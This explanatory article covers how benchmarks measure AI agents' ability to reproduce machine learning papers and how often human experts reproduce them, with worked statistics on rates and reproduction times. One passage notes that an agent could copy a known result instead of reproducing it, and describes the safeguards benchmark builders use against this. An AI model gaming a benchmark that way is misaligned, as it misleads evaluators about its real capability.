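# AI research-automation benchmarks and the human record of reproducing machine learning papers

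## What it means to reproduce a machine learning result

Machine learning is the branch of computing in which programs learn skills from examples instead of following hand-written rules. In most machine learning papers, researchers train a model, test it, and report a number, such as the share of test images it labels correctly. Reproducing a paper means getting results consistent with those it reports. Students do this as coursework, and engineers do it when they want to build on a method. In recent years researchers have also given this task to AI agents, and people now cite the agents' scores in arguments about how soon AI could do AI research by itself.

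Such scores are hard to interpret on their own. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 33 papers that had no released code, and the best agent reproduced 15% of them using the text and public datasets. That would be close to human level if experienced engineers managed 20% with the same materials, but far below it if they managed 90%. Even the best possible reproducer might not reach 100%, because some papers are wrong and others omit a step that nobody could guess. If at most 60% of such papers could be reproduced, then 15% would be a quarter of what was achievable. *RECLAIM* had no human reproductions for comparison because of the effort they would have taken.

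Interpreting a benchmark score therefore requires three other numbers. The *human base rate* is the share of attempted papers that human experts reproduce under a stated criterion, level of access and amount of effort. The *human baseline* is the score people get on the same benchmark tasks given to the agents. The *ceiling* is the share of tasks that a perfect reproducer could complete with the materials supplied, and it is usually unknown.

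### The parts of a paper

An invented example helps here. Suppose a team publishes a paper on recognising birds in photographs.

The *method* is a new way of choosing which photographs the model trains on. Ordinary training shows the model every photograph equally often. The team instead draws photographs by lottery. Each photograph starts with one ticket, and its tickets double whenever the model names the wrong species. The chance of drawing photograph *i* is its ticket count divided by the total, *t*ᵢ / Σⱼ *t*ⱼ. If the model mislabels 4,000 of 40,000 photographs on the first pass, those 4,000 hold 8,000 of the 44,000 tickets and make up about 18% of the next pass, up from 10%.

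The *data* are 50,000 public photographs of 40 species, split into 40,000 for training, 5,000 for tuning and 5,000 for the final test. *Hyperparameters* are the settings that researchers choose before training starts, such as the number of passes over the data (90 here) or how much the model changes after each batch of photographs. A *random seed* is the number that starts the computer's random number generator, and it determines the model's starting state and the order of the draws. The team trains with three seeds and gets accuracies of 91.1%, 91.4% and 91.7%. The *trained weights* are the millions of numbers inside the model when training ends, and anyone who has them can use the model without training it again. The *reported number* is the average accuracy across the three seeds, 91.4%, compared with 88.1% for the same model with ordinary training.

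In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) sort studies into four types by what their authors share: text only, text and code, text and data, or all three. The text is never complete. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) write in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* that a paper "lossily compresses the research that led to a discovery". When Gundersen and colleagues tried to reproduce well-known articles, they found missing hyperparameters, unspecified seeds, and datasets with no explanation of how they had been split.

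The bird paper has two gaps of this kind. Its text does not specify whether the tickets go back to one after each pass. It also does not mention that the team's code mirrors half of the photographs left to right in the lottery runs but not in the ordinary ones.

### Three routes to 91.4%

A *rerun* is a reproduction that uses the authors' own code and data. In the simplest case, a second team downloads the code, the test photographs and the trained weights, installs the software the code needs, and runs the test script. If the weights come from the seed that scored 91.4%, the script should print 91.4%. Success shows that the files produce the published number and that they run on someone else's computer. The result can still differ slightly because, as Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024) point out in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, many mathematical operations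 give slightly different answers on different hardware.

A rerun cannot catch a fault in the files. If 300 of the test photographs were accidentally included in the training photographs, the 91.4% score is inflated because the model was trained on part of the test, and a rerun will return the same score. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) lists this copying of mistakes among the objections that researchers raised when NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, introduced a code submission policy.

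Researchers often release their code and data but not the weights. The second team must then do a *retraining*, which is still a rerun but takes far more computing time. The score can also change by chance. With a new random seed, the bird model might score 91.0%, and whether that counts as a reproduction depends on the *tolerance*, the margin that the reproducers set in advance. That score would fall within a margin of half a point but outside one of 0.3 points. Gundersen and colleagues would call the outcome consistent, though not identical, since 91.0% still supports the conclusion that the lottery beats ordinary training. Retraining tests whether the result comes from the procedure or from one lucky set of weights.

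Tolerances can also be too loose. *From Reproduction to Replication* (Kim, Wilf and colleagues, 2025) accepts results within 5% of the reference value. For the bird paper, that rule would accept anything from 86.8% to 96.0%, including the result of a model trained the ordinary way, with no lottery. Agents must match several experiments per task on average, which makes an accidental pass less likely, but the margin should still be smaller than the improvement the original paper reports.

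In a *reimplementation*, the second team writes new code from the paper, so gaps in the text matter. Here the text could mean that tickets reset after each pass or that they never reset. If they reset, no photograph ever holds more than two. If they don't, a photograph that the model mislabels ten times holds 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and training drifts towards a handful of difficult or wrongly labelled pictures. Suppose the team picks one reading and gets 89.0%. That result alone doesn't show whether the code has a bug, the team guessed wrong about the tickets, or most of the published gain came from the mirrored photographs, in which case the paper's number is real but its explanation is mistaken.

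A successful reimplementation is stronger evidence than a successful rerun, because it shows that the description is sufficient and that the idea works outside the original program. Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, calls this independent reproducibility and argues that any scientifically sound and complete paper should have it. Barba (2018), in *Terminologies for Reproducible Research*, recounts an older counterargument by the Stanford statistician David Donoho and co-authors, who were answering people who wanted every check to start from scratch. They argued that when two independent programs disagree, the only way to find out why is to compare the code and data in detail. The bird paper supports both arguments, because reimplementation exposes the problem but only the released code reveals the mirroring.

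A reproducer can also start with part of the code. Kim and colleagues took the working code of four papers, deleted some of its functions, and asked agents to fill in the missing code. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, passed 36.5% of the tasks with one function missing and 9.6% with two. A success rate therefore means little without a description of what the reproducer was given.

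### Two words with swapped meanings

Some papers swap the meanings that others give to "reproduce" and "replicate". Barba traces the history of the two terms. In 1992 the group of Jon Claerbout, a Stanford geophysicist, described research as reproducible if colleagues could regenerate its figures with a single command. Later writers kept "replication" for a new study with new data. In 2009 Chris Drummond reversed the two words in a paper for a machine learning workshop, and others followed. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that publishes computing research, adopted a similarly reversed usage in 2016 for the badges it puts on papers. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped the definitions to match other sciences. A "Results Replicated" badge from 2019 therefore means the same thing as a "Results Reproduced" badge from 2021.

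The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) uses "reproducibility" for work with the original data and code, and "replicability" for work with newly collected data. Neither term covers the most common hard case in machine learning, new code on the same public data, which Pineau and colleagues call "robust". Researchers also use these terms for many different problems. Raff and colleagues reviewed 101 papers that described themselves as about repeatability, reproducibility or replicability and sorted them into eight topics. The largest topic, with about a fifth of the papers, was how to decide which of several models is best.

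The confusion over terminology extends to tests for AI agents. *PaperBench*, an OpenAI test (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), uses "replicate" for building everything from scratch and "reproduce" for running the agent's finished code on a clean machine.

| Source | Running the authors' code | Writing new code from the paper |
|---|---|---|
| ACM badges, 2016 to May 2020 | replicated | reproduced |
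| ACM badges since May 2020 | reproduced | replicated |
| National Academies | reproducibility | no term, unless the data are new as well |
| Pineau and colleagues | reproducible | robust |
| Kim and colleagues | reproduction | replication |
| Starace and colleagues | outside the test | replication |
| Salunkhe and colleagues | reproduction | reproduction |

Barba advises writers to always define their terms. From here on, *reproduction* means using any faithful method to obtain results consistent with those a paper reports. This includes what some benchmarks call replication. A *rerun* uses the authors' code and data, and a *reimplementation* uses new code written from the paper.

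### Agents, benchmarks and judges

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text, including computer code. An *agent* is a language model that uses tools over many steps, such as a shell (a window for typing commands) and GPUs (the chips on which researchers train models). The model issues a command, reads the output, and chooses the next command. An agent reimplementing the bird paper might download the photographs, write a training script, fix it if it crashes, run it for a long time, and compare the results with the published table.

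A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when models score close to 100%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that success on *CORE-Bench* (2024), where agents rerun published code, went from roughly 20% to saturation in fifteen months.

Starace and colleagues found that a human expert could need tens of hours to grade a single attempt. Most of the newer benchmarks therefore use a *judge*, a language model that grades in place of a human. Salunkhe and colleagues instruct their judge to treat the agent's final report as unverified and to trace every number back to the run that produced it.

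Judges can score reproductions in two ways. A *rubric score* gives partial credit. The grader breaks the paper into many small requirements, gives each a weight, and adds up the weights of those that the attempt meets. The *full-reproduction rate* is the share of papers whose target result the agent recovers within a set tolerance. For example, a rubric for the bird paper might put 40% of the weight on correct code, 30% on running it, and 30% on matching the accuracy. An agent that writes correct code and runs it, but gets 89.0% accuracy, which is outside the tolerance, would have a rubric score of 70%. The same attempt would count as zero towards the full-reproduction rate.

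### Automated AI research, and why reproduction became a test for it

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research and development into four stages: finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments (which includes writing the code), running them, and analysing the results. AI's share of this work can range from suggesting a hypothesis to carrying out every stage. Here, *automated AI R&D* means that AI systems do the research and engineering that produces better AI, with little or no human work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses "recursive self-improvement" for a system that designs and develops its own successor, and wrote in June 2026 that AI had not reached that point.

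An *intelligence explosion* is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI capability caused by AI improving AI. In the mechanism Chan and colleagues describe, AI systems would improve the software behind AI, the improved systems would be better at finding further improvements, and many copies would work in parallel around the clock. But experiments also need computing hardware, which better software does not supply, so a hardware shortage could slow the process. Chan and colleagues think at least some speed-up is plausible but call the empirical evidence limited.

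Forecasters want early signs of whether AI could do research, but original research is hard to score because nobody knows the right answer beforehand and experts disagree about quality. An attempt to reproduce a published result can be checked against the original. It also takes much of what a working researcher does: understanding the paper, writing the code, and running, monitoring and debugging the experiments. Starace and colleagues estimate that each task in their benchmark, PaperBench, would take a human expert at least several days. They proposed it as a measure for the safety frameworks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind use to track how far their models can act, or do AI research, on their own. Conferences publish new papers every year, so benchmark builders can replace tasks that models may have seen in training.

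An agent could copy a known result instead of reproducing it. To prevent this, Kim and colleagues remove the numerical results from the papers before agents see them, while Starace and colleagues bar agents from the authors' repositories and give a score of zero to any agent that views them.

Reproduction also has practical uses. CORE-Bench suggests that authors could check their own work before publication and that journal editors could check submissions. Falck and colleagues use reproduction to train agents. In each of their 242 training tasks, an agent must recreate a figure that it cannot see, and they hold back 68 more tasks for testing. They reason that an incomplete paper forces the reproducer to form guesses and test them. An agent would be doing a modest piece of research if it tried both ticket rules on a small sample of bird photographs to see which came closer to the published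 accuracy.

Anthropic calls the ability to reproduce research a prerequisite for original work, which is a weaker claim than calling it a substitute. Someone reproducing the bird paper doesn't have to come up with the lottery or decide that it is worth a month of computing time. Reproduction involves almost none of the first of the four stages that Chan and colleagues list.

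## How often human experts reproduce published results

The best-known estimate of the human reproduction rate is 63.5%, from Raff, who tried to reimplement 255 papers on his own and succeeded with 162. *Position* (2026), a paper on making research easier to verify, still cited this figure in September 2026. Other researchers have measured rates from 0% to 86%. Several other percentages cited alongside these do not come from reproduction attempts.

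### Writing the code from the paper

The papers Raff tried to reproduce appeared between 1984 and 2017, most of them after 2000, and he made his first attempts between 2012 and 2017. Each paper proposed at least one new algorithm. He wrote the code himself, with standard libraries, and did not consult the authors' code. He left out papers by advisers, coworkers and close friends, because familiarity with an author could bias the results. He also left out any paper whose code he had seen before reproducing it. That rule kept the test strict, but it could also raise the success rate, because it excluded papers whose code he opened after failing to reproduce them.

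He counted a paper as reproduced if his own code confirmed at least 75% of its claims. Three looser rules covered claims that were hard to match exactly:

- If a paper claimed a speed-up of several orders of magnitude, the same order of magnitude was enough. A measured 300-fold speed-up would confirm a claimed 700-fold one.
- If a paper ranked its method against others, at least 90% of the rankings had to hold. In Raff's example, a method is the most accurate on 95% of tasks, and the reproduction must come first on at least 90% of that share. He gives the result as 81%, but 0.95 × 0.90 is 85.5%.
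- As a last resort, he accepted numbers within 10% of the published ones, or better. For results without numbers, such as the quality of generated images, he used his own judgement.

The last rule is lenient. For the bird paper, any accuracy above 82.3% would pass, and that is well below the score from ordinary training. Gundersen and colleagues add that Raff's paper is unclear about what he counted as a claim and how he evaluated one.

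Raff wrote to the authors about 50 of the papers and got replies about 26. He reproduced 22 of those 26, but only one of the 24 for which he got no reply. Gundersen and colleagues misread this as a rise from 63.5% to 84% after contact with the authors. The 84% covers only the 26 papers with replies, while the 63.5% is his rate for all 255 papers, including those 26. He reproduced 23 of the 50 papers he asked about (46%), compared with 139 of the other 205 (68%), presumably because he wrote mostly when he was stuck.

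If the 255 papers were a random sample, the statistical uncertainty would be modest. The standard error of a proportion *p* measured on *n* papers is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here is √(0.635 × 0.365 / 255), or 3.0 percentage points. The 95% interval, about 1.96 standard errors in each direction, is 57.6% to 69.4%. Wilson's method, which works better for small samples, gives nearly the same interval, 57.5% to 69.2%.

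This interval covers only how much the rate might change if Raff took another 255 papers from the same pool and worked on them in the same way. It leaves out two larger sources of uncertainty, how the papers were chosen and who tried to reproduce them.

Raff chose papers that interested him, and he attempted most of them while building JSAT, his own machine learning library. Many described common methods that other people had already reproduced, so he could turn to lecture notes when a paper was unclear. He never reproduced a paper that needed a computing cluster, or any of those on Bayesian methods or fairness. A different mix of papers could easily push the rate outside the interval. If, hypothetically, a quarter of his sample were textbook methods and he reproduced 90% of those, his rate on the rest would be about 55%.

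The second problem is that Raff made all 255 attempts himself, so they measure his success rate precisely but provide little evidence about other people's. Gundersen and colleagues think 63.5% is probably too high for machine learning as a whole, partly because practice with similar methods makes the next one easier to reproduce. Raff's data give that explanation little support, since his success did not depend on the year he first tried a paper. He warns that people with a different education or career might find different papers easy. He also allowed himself far more time than most people would, up to four and a half years of on-and-off work on one paper.

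### What difference the authors' code makes

Gundersen and colleagues selected the ten most cited empirical AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016, by citation counts in January 2018. They rejected eight of the 30 because the work required data or hardware that they could not practically obtain. They found both code and data for seven of the remaining 22 papers, and only data for the other 15. They spent at most 40 hours on each paper and did not contact its authors.

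Of 22 attempts, six reproduced the paper fully, five reproduced it partially, six failed, and five gave no result. The success rate is 50% counting partial successes and 27% without them. Treating the eight rejected papers as failures lowers these rates to 37% and 20%.

The team succeeded at least partially with six of the seven papers that had code and data (86%), but with only five of the 15 that had data alone (33%). The gap is wider for full successes, with five of seven against one of 15. Because the groups are very small, the 95% Wilson intervals for the first two rates are wide, at 49% to 97% and 15% to 58%. If code made no difference, a gap at least as large as 86% to 33% would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

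Raff never used the authors' code, and he did no better on papers whose authors had released it. His results count against one reason for giving the code itself less credit, which is that researchers who release code might also write clearer papers.

Gundersen and colleagues define an experiment as one method run on one dataset. They call a paper a full success if every experiment they completed agreed with the original, even if they left others unfinished. They completed all the experiments for only three of the 22 papers. One paper counts as a full success because the only experiment they completed, out of ten, agreed with the original. Another counts as a partial success, although they completed all 46 of its experiments and confirmed 34.

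The published table allows something like Raff's criterion to be applied to the same attempts. If each experiment counts as a claim and unfinished experiments count as unconfirmed, only two of the 22 papers (9%) reach 75%. If unfinished experiments are left out, six do (27%). The comparison is rough because experiments and claims are different units, but it shows how much a rate can change without any experiment being rerun. The team's own labels also differ within a preprint by Gundersen and colleagues, which gives six full and five partial successes in its text but one full and nine partial successes in its results table for the same runs.

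Gundersen and colleagues give reasons why their 50% reproduction rate could be too high or too low. The papers had a median of 1,666 citations, and heavily cited work is probably more reliable than average, which would make the rate too high. It could be too low because all the papers predate the checklists that conferences introduced to encourage authors to share code and data.

### Trying to run what the authors released

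Most of the remaining studies reran existing code. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) checked papers on recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products to a user. They searched four conference series from 2015 to 2018 and found 18 papers that used neural networks to produce ranked lists of suggestions. If a paper's code or data were not public, they wrote to all its authors and waited 30 days for a reply. They classed a paper as reproducible if its code worked with minimal changes, at least one of its datasets was available, and they could recover how its authors had split the data. Seven of the 18 papers (39%) met these criteria.

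An extended version, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), covers two more conferences and reports that 12 of 26 papers (46%) were reproducible. According to a footnote, papers did not have to match their published numbers to count as reproducible, and three of the 12 did not match them exactly. Requiring an exact match lowers the rate to nine of 26 (35%).

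These rates are lower than Raff's, even though the researchers had the authors' programs, because the recommender studies count a paper without working code as a failure. Raff could attempt a paper whether or not its authors had released anything. Among the 12 recommender papers with a usable setup, the researchers reproduced the published numbers for nine, or 75%, which is much closer to the 86% that Gundersen and colleagues found for papers with code and data.

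Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (2025), in *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models*, repeated the exercise on newer papers about systems that try to infer what a user wants at the moment, such as a present for someone else. The team got the code running for five of 13 papers (38%) and noted that the rate had hardly changed since 2019. For two of the five, the authors' code and settings did not reproduce the published results.

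One of those two reruns scored more than twice as high as the published result on a music dataset. The team investigated and found that the training and test data overlapped for 17,290 of 23,566 users.

A paper can count as reproducible even if its main claim is false. Most of the papers in these studies claimed that a new model beat older ones, so Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues carefully tuned several simple methods and ran them on the same data. In the first study, six of the seven reproducible models did not consistently beat the simple methods. On one dataset, recommending the most popular items to everyone put the right item in the top five 54% of the time, compared with 42% for the neural model. For each of the five models that Shehzad and colleagues tested, at least one traditional method consistently did better.

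The lowest rate comes from recent research on language models. For *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering Studies*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) collected 85 papers from two 2024 software engineering conferences. Sixty-nine used OpenAI's models, and 18 of those appeared to come with complete code and data, but only five were complete enough to run. The team ran each of the five several times and checked whether the published figures fell within the range that covered 95% of their own results. They could not fully reproduce any of them, though two seemed partly reproducible.

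The experiments in these papers call a commercial model over the internet, and the company can update or withdraw it. Most older machine learning papers don't have this weakness. The result suggests that papers that depend on such models may be hard to reproduce, but it comes from software engineering and does not apply to papers whose authors trained their own models.

### Counting scores instead of papers

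The best-known figure for natural language processing comes from *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (Belz, Shimorina and colleagues, 2021), which gathered published attempts to repeat earlier experiments under the same conditions. It matched 549 original scores, from 34 pairs of papers, with the outcomes of the later attempts. In 36 cases the attempt produced no score, and only 77 of the remaining 513 scores were identical to the originals.

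The new score equaled the original in 77 of the 513 pairs that Belz and colleagues examined. They report this as 14.03%, but 77 is 15.0% of 513 and 14.03% of 549. The new score was worse than the original in 258 pairs and better in 178, so 59.2% of the scores that differed were worse. *From Guidelines to Practice* (2026) repeats this as 59.2% of cases, but 258 of 513 is 50.3%.

The 15% rate counts only scores that exactly matched the originals. Of the scores that differed, about two-fifths were within 1% of the original and about three-quarters were within 5%. The reproduction rate for all comparable scores therefore rises to roughly 50% if differences of up to 1% are allowed, and to nearly 80% if differences of up to 5% are allowed.

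Most of the 77 identical scores came from one study in the review, by Wieling and colleagues in 2018. In that study, a single master's student tried to reproduce ten papers with available code and data, with a limit of eight hours and help from the original authors where needed. The student obtained 60 identical scores out of 120. In all the other studies combined, only 17 of 419 comparable scores (4%) were identical. An average over such different situations does not describe any of them well. The review also covers only published attempts, and researchers may be keener to write up a surprising failure than an uneventful success.

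In REPROLANG, a shared task run in 2020, four teams tried to reproduce the same published system for grading language learners' writing. All four reported similarly large deviations from the published results, yet only one concluded that the reproduction had failed. The organisers had not told participants how close the results had to be.

Larger reproduction exercises have not produced a success rate. For the NeurIPS conference in 2019, volunteers signed up to reproduce 173 papers, many as course projects, and 84 of the resulting reports went to reviewers. Pineau and colleagues, who organised the programme, declined to turn the reports into a "reproducibility score" because most findings were too mixed to summarise so coarsely. A percentage based on the 84 reports would also be hard to interpret, since teams that got stuck may have been less likely to submit a report.

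Specialist conference tracks also provide limited evidence of how often experts can reproduce published results. *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems* (Said and Bellogín, 2026) reviewed 51 papers from 2020 to 2025 in a track devoted to reproducibility, and found that they often extended the earlier experiments with new models or measures instead of strictly repeating them.

### Rates inferred without any attempts

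Some percentages describe how well authors document their work. Gundersen and Kjensmo, in *State of the Art* (2018), surveyed 400 papers from two AI conferences and recorded which details each one gave about its method, data and experiments, but did not try to reproduce any of them. They found that papers documented between 20% and 30% of the items in each of the three groups, and that none documented everything. Raff cites this result as a reproducibility rate of 26%, as do Gundersen and colleagues, but a paper can omit most of the listed items and still be reproducible if a competent reader can work out the rest. Raff's much higher figure suggests that this happens often.

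The most ambitious inferred estimate appeared in June 2026. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used language models to read 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024, of which 52,328 were empirical. The language models recorded whether each paper linked to code and used public data. The share of empirical papers with both rose from 11% to 64%. The share with public data but no code fell from about 57% to 27%. Coakley and colleagues then applied the two success rates from Gundersen and colleagues:

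estimated rate = 0.86 × (share with code and public data) + 0.33 × (share with public data only)

This estimate is 64% for 2024 (0.86 × 64% + 0.33 × 27%) and 28% for 2014. According to the paper, both figures are inferred, and no papers were tested directly.

The rise in sharing is well supported by data from tens of thousands of papers, but the conversion into a reproduction rate relies on 22 papers, all highly cited and none later than 2016. The estimate for 2024 would range from 35%, if both success rates were at the bottom of their 95% intervals, to 78%, if both were at the top. The 86% and 33% also include partial successes. With full successes only, the same calculation gives about 12% for 2014 and 48% for 2024.

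Papers with private data also have a large effect on the estimate. Coakley and colleagues write that they excluded these papers, but their weights are shares of all empirical papers, so the private-data papers in effect count as failures. Leaving them out gives about 42% for 2014 and 70% for 2024, a much smaller rise. The calculation also treats any link to code as equal to the code that Gundersen and colleagues worked with, but Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues often found that released code was only a skeleton or did not run.

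Direct evidence that reproduction rates are rising is mixed. Raff found no relation between a paper's year of publication and whether he could reproduce it, but he never used the authors' code, so better code sharing could not have helped him. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues found some improvement between 2015 and 2018, and Shehzad and colleagues found almost none after that.

Surveys of researchers add to the confusion. Pineau and colleagues cite a 2016 survey in the journal *Nature* in which more than 70% of scientists said they had failed to reproduce someone else's experiment. That share of scientists implies little about the share of papers that can't be reproduced. If nine in ten attempts succeeded, about 72% of scientists who had made twelve attempts would have failed at least once (1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 0.72). A survey that counts attempts is more useful. Belz and colleagues cite one from 2019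 in which 56.7% of attempts to reproduce another team's results failed to reach the same conclusions, which implies a success rate of about 43%. That figure depends on what respondents remembered and chose to report.

### Why the rates differ

The table compares the main figures. Its intervals use Wilson's method and, like the one for Raff, account only for chance variation in which papers were sampled.

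| Study | Sample | Access and effort | What counted as success | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Measured** | | | | | |
| Raff | 255 papers, chosen by interest | Text, some help from authors; up to 4.5 years | 75% of claims, with looser fallback rules | 162 (63.5%) | 57–69% |
| Gundersen and colleagues | 7 highly cited papers | Code and data; up to 40 hours | At least one experiment confirmed | 6 (86%) | 49–97% |
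| Gundersen and colleagues | 15 highly cited papers | Data only; up to 40 hours | At least one experiment confirmed | 5 (33%) | 15–58% |
| Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues | 18 recommender papers | Authors' code and data; "reasonable effort" | Code runs and data are usable | 7 (39%) | 20–61% |
| Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues, extended | 26 recommender papers, including the 18 | As above | As above | 12 (46%) | 29–65% |
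| Shehzad and colleagues | 13 recommender papers | As above | As above | 5 (38%) | 18–64% |
| Angermeir and colleagues | 18 language-model papers | Authors' code, commercial models | Published figures within the range of repeated runs | 0 fully, 2 partly (11%) | 3–33% |
| Belz and colleagues | 513 scores | Varied | Identical score | 77 (15%) | Not meaningful, since scores from one paper are related |
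| **Inferred** | | | | | |
| Gundersen and Kjensmo | 400 papers | No attempts | Share of details documented | 26% | – |
| Coakley and colleagues | 52,328 papers | No attempts | Earlier success rates applied to sharing | 28% (2014), 64% (2024) | – |

Much of the spread comes from where the counting starts. A rerun can fail because the materials are missing, or because they are present and do not give the published result. The overall rate is the product of two shares:

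overall rate = (share of papers with usable materials) × (share of those that give the result)

As a share of all the papers the researchers selected, the rate is 35% (12/26 × 9/12) in the extended recommender study and 37% (22/30 × 11/22) for Gundersen and colleagues. These rates are nearly equal, although the two studies look far apart in the table and their criteria differ. For Angermeir and colleagues, the same calculation starts from the 69 papers that used OpenAI's models and gives two partial successes, or 3%.

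The criterion matters about as much, because a higher number in the table can reflect an easier test. In Raff's 63.5%, a paper counts as reproduced if most of its claims hold. In the 86% for papers with code, one confirmed experiment is enough. The recommender studies require only that the experiment can run, whatever its result.

More effort, like more access to materials, makes a result more likely to be reproduced. Gundersen and colleagues ran out of time on 12 of their 22 papers, including some that came with code. Some of the five that gave no result might have been reproduced with another week, so their 50% rate is what a small team manages in 40 hours. Raff had no such limit, which may be one reason he did better with only the text than they did with the text and the data. The two samples differ too much to confirm this, since Raff worked largely on methods he knew and Gundersen and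 colleagues worked across the whole of AI.

The least understood source of variation is the person reproducing the papers. Raff worked alone, Wieling and colleagues relied on one student, and the other teams reported their results as a group. None of the studies in the table had several experts work separately on the same papers, so nobody can calculate from them how much the success rate varies between experts.

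## How much time and money a reproduction takes

Reproduction rates also depend on when people stop trying. If an attempt is unfinished at a deadline, such as the 40 hours that Gundersen and colleagues allowed, the paper might be impossible to reproduce, or it might need another month. A count of successes and failures doesn't distinguish these cases, so a success rate is incomplete without its time limit.

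Raff saw part of this problem in his original study, so he left out papers published from 2018 onwards. Some papers take longer to reproduce than others, and the newest would have looked less reproducible only because he had had less time to work on them. In *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis* (2021), he asked how long each paper took to reproduce, not only whether he had succeeded.

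### Ten invented papers

Survival analysis comes from medicine, where researchers use it to study how long patients live. It tracks the time until an event, which in Raff's version is a successful reproduction. A short survival time means that a paper was reproduced quickly, and an infinite one means that no amount of effort can reproduce it.

In this method, the *survival curve* gives the share of papers still unreproduced after a given time. The *hazard* is the chance that a paper still unreproduced will be reproduced in the next short period, such as a day. *Censoring* means that observation ended before the paper was reproduced. If someone drops a paper after 30 days, for example, its reproduction time is known only to be longer than 30 days.

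Suppose an engineer starts ten papers and reproduces seven of them, on days 1, 2, 5, 9, 12, 45 and 120. She abandons one on day 6 and another on day 30 because of other deadlines. She is still working on the tenth after six months.

| Cut-off | Papers reproduced | Rate if unfinished papers count as failures | Possible range | Kaplan–Meier estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 2 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
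| 2 weeks | 5 | 50% | 50–60% | 53% |
| 6 months | 7 | 70% | 70–90% | 84% |

The engineer's rate on the same papers is 20%, 50% or 70%, depending on the cut-off. The fourth column gives a range because she abandoned two papers and might have finished one or both in time.

The last column uses a standard method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which calculates the survival curve *S* one success at a time:

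*S*(*t*) = product of (1 − *d*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ) over all success times up to *t*

Here *n*ᵢ is the number of papers still in progress just before a success, and *d*ᵢ is the number reproduced at that moment. After the first three successes, *S* is 0.7. The paper abandoned on day 6 is no longer counted, so six papers are in progress on day 9. One of them is reproduced that day, so the hazard is 1/6 and *S* falls to 0.7 × 5/6, or 0.58. By six months *S* has fallen to 0.16, so the estimated success rate is 84%.

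The estimate assumes that the abandoned papers were no harder than those still in progress at the time. That is reasonable if a deadline interrupted the work, but people also give up on papers because they are getting nowhere, and in that case 84% is too high.

### How long Raff's papers took

Raff had not kept a timesheet, so he reconstructed the times from other records. He took the start dates from Mendeley, a program for organising papers, and the finish dates from the change history of JSAT, his software library. He could date 90 of his 162 successful reproductions this way.

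Half of these 90 papers took less than 53.5 days to reproduce, but the average was 218.8 days because a minority took many months or years. If he had stopped work on each paper after 53.5 days, he would have reproduced about 81 of his 255 papers, or 32%, which is half the published rate. This estimate assumes that the undated successes took about as long as the dated ones.

Raff's reproduction times are in calendar days from start to finish and include weeks when he did no work on the paper. He worked on several papers at once and had no record of interruptions from jobs or other events, so a 50-day reproduction could have taken two days of work or thirty.

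He also had no times for his 93 failures. He treated them as censored and assumed he had spent 218.8 days on each, because he thought he had probably spent longer on failures than on successes. Assuming 53.5 days instead changed the exact results but not the general pattern.

This assumption is good enough for comparing types of paper, but not for estimating how many papers are impossible to reproduce. Every failure leaves the count on day 218.8. After that, only papers he eventually reproduced remain, so a Kaplan–Meier curve would fall to zero, as if every paper could be reproduced given enough time. Leaving out the 72 undated successes also lowers the sample's success rate to 49% (90 of 183 papers).

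In The Gradient's *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning*, Raff calls his overall success rate a lower bound.

### What makes the work faster or slower

To compare papers, Raff used a Cox model, which gives every paper the same basic hazard over time and multiplies it by a factor that depends on the paper's features:

λ(*t* | *x*) = λ₀(*t*) × exp(*β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂ + …)

In this formula, λ₀(*t*) is the baseline hazard on day *t*, the *x*'s describe the paper, and the *β*'s measure how much each feature matters. Each exp(*β*) is a hazard ratio. A ratio of 2 doubles the chance of finishing on any given day, and a ratio of 0.5 halves it. Four features had a statistically significant relationship with the hazard.

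| Feature | Hazard ratios |
|---|---|
| Readability | Excellent 4.46, good 2.70, OK 0.85, low 0.27 |
| Pseudocode (an outline of the program) | None 1.97, ordinary 0.98, close to real code 0.97, list of steps 0.52 |
| Difficulty of the algorithm | Low 1.56, medium 0.66, high 0.98 |
| Emphasis | Balanced 1.57, empirical 0.86, theoretical 0.73 |

Readability mattered most. The hazard ratio between the best and worst categories is about 16, so if a badly written paper had a 1% chance of being reproduced on a given day, an excellently written one would have about a 16% chance. Raff describes excellent readability as cutting the time by a factor of 4.46, but that figure is a hazard ratio, which multiplies the daily chance of success. It translates directly into time only if the baseline chance stays the same from day to day.

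Papers with no pseudocode were the quickest to reproduce, and the slowest were those whose pseudocode listed brief steps that each pointed to another section. Raff argues that such lists force the reader to jump back and forth, while clear prose can describe a process just as well as pseudocode.

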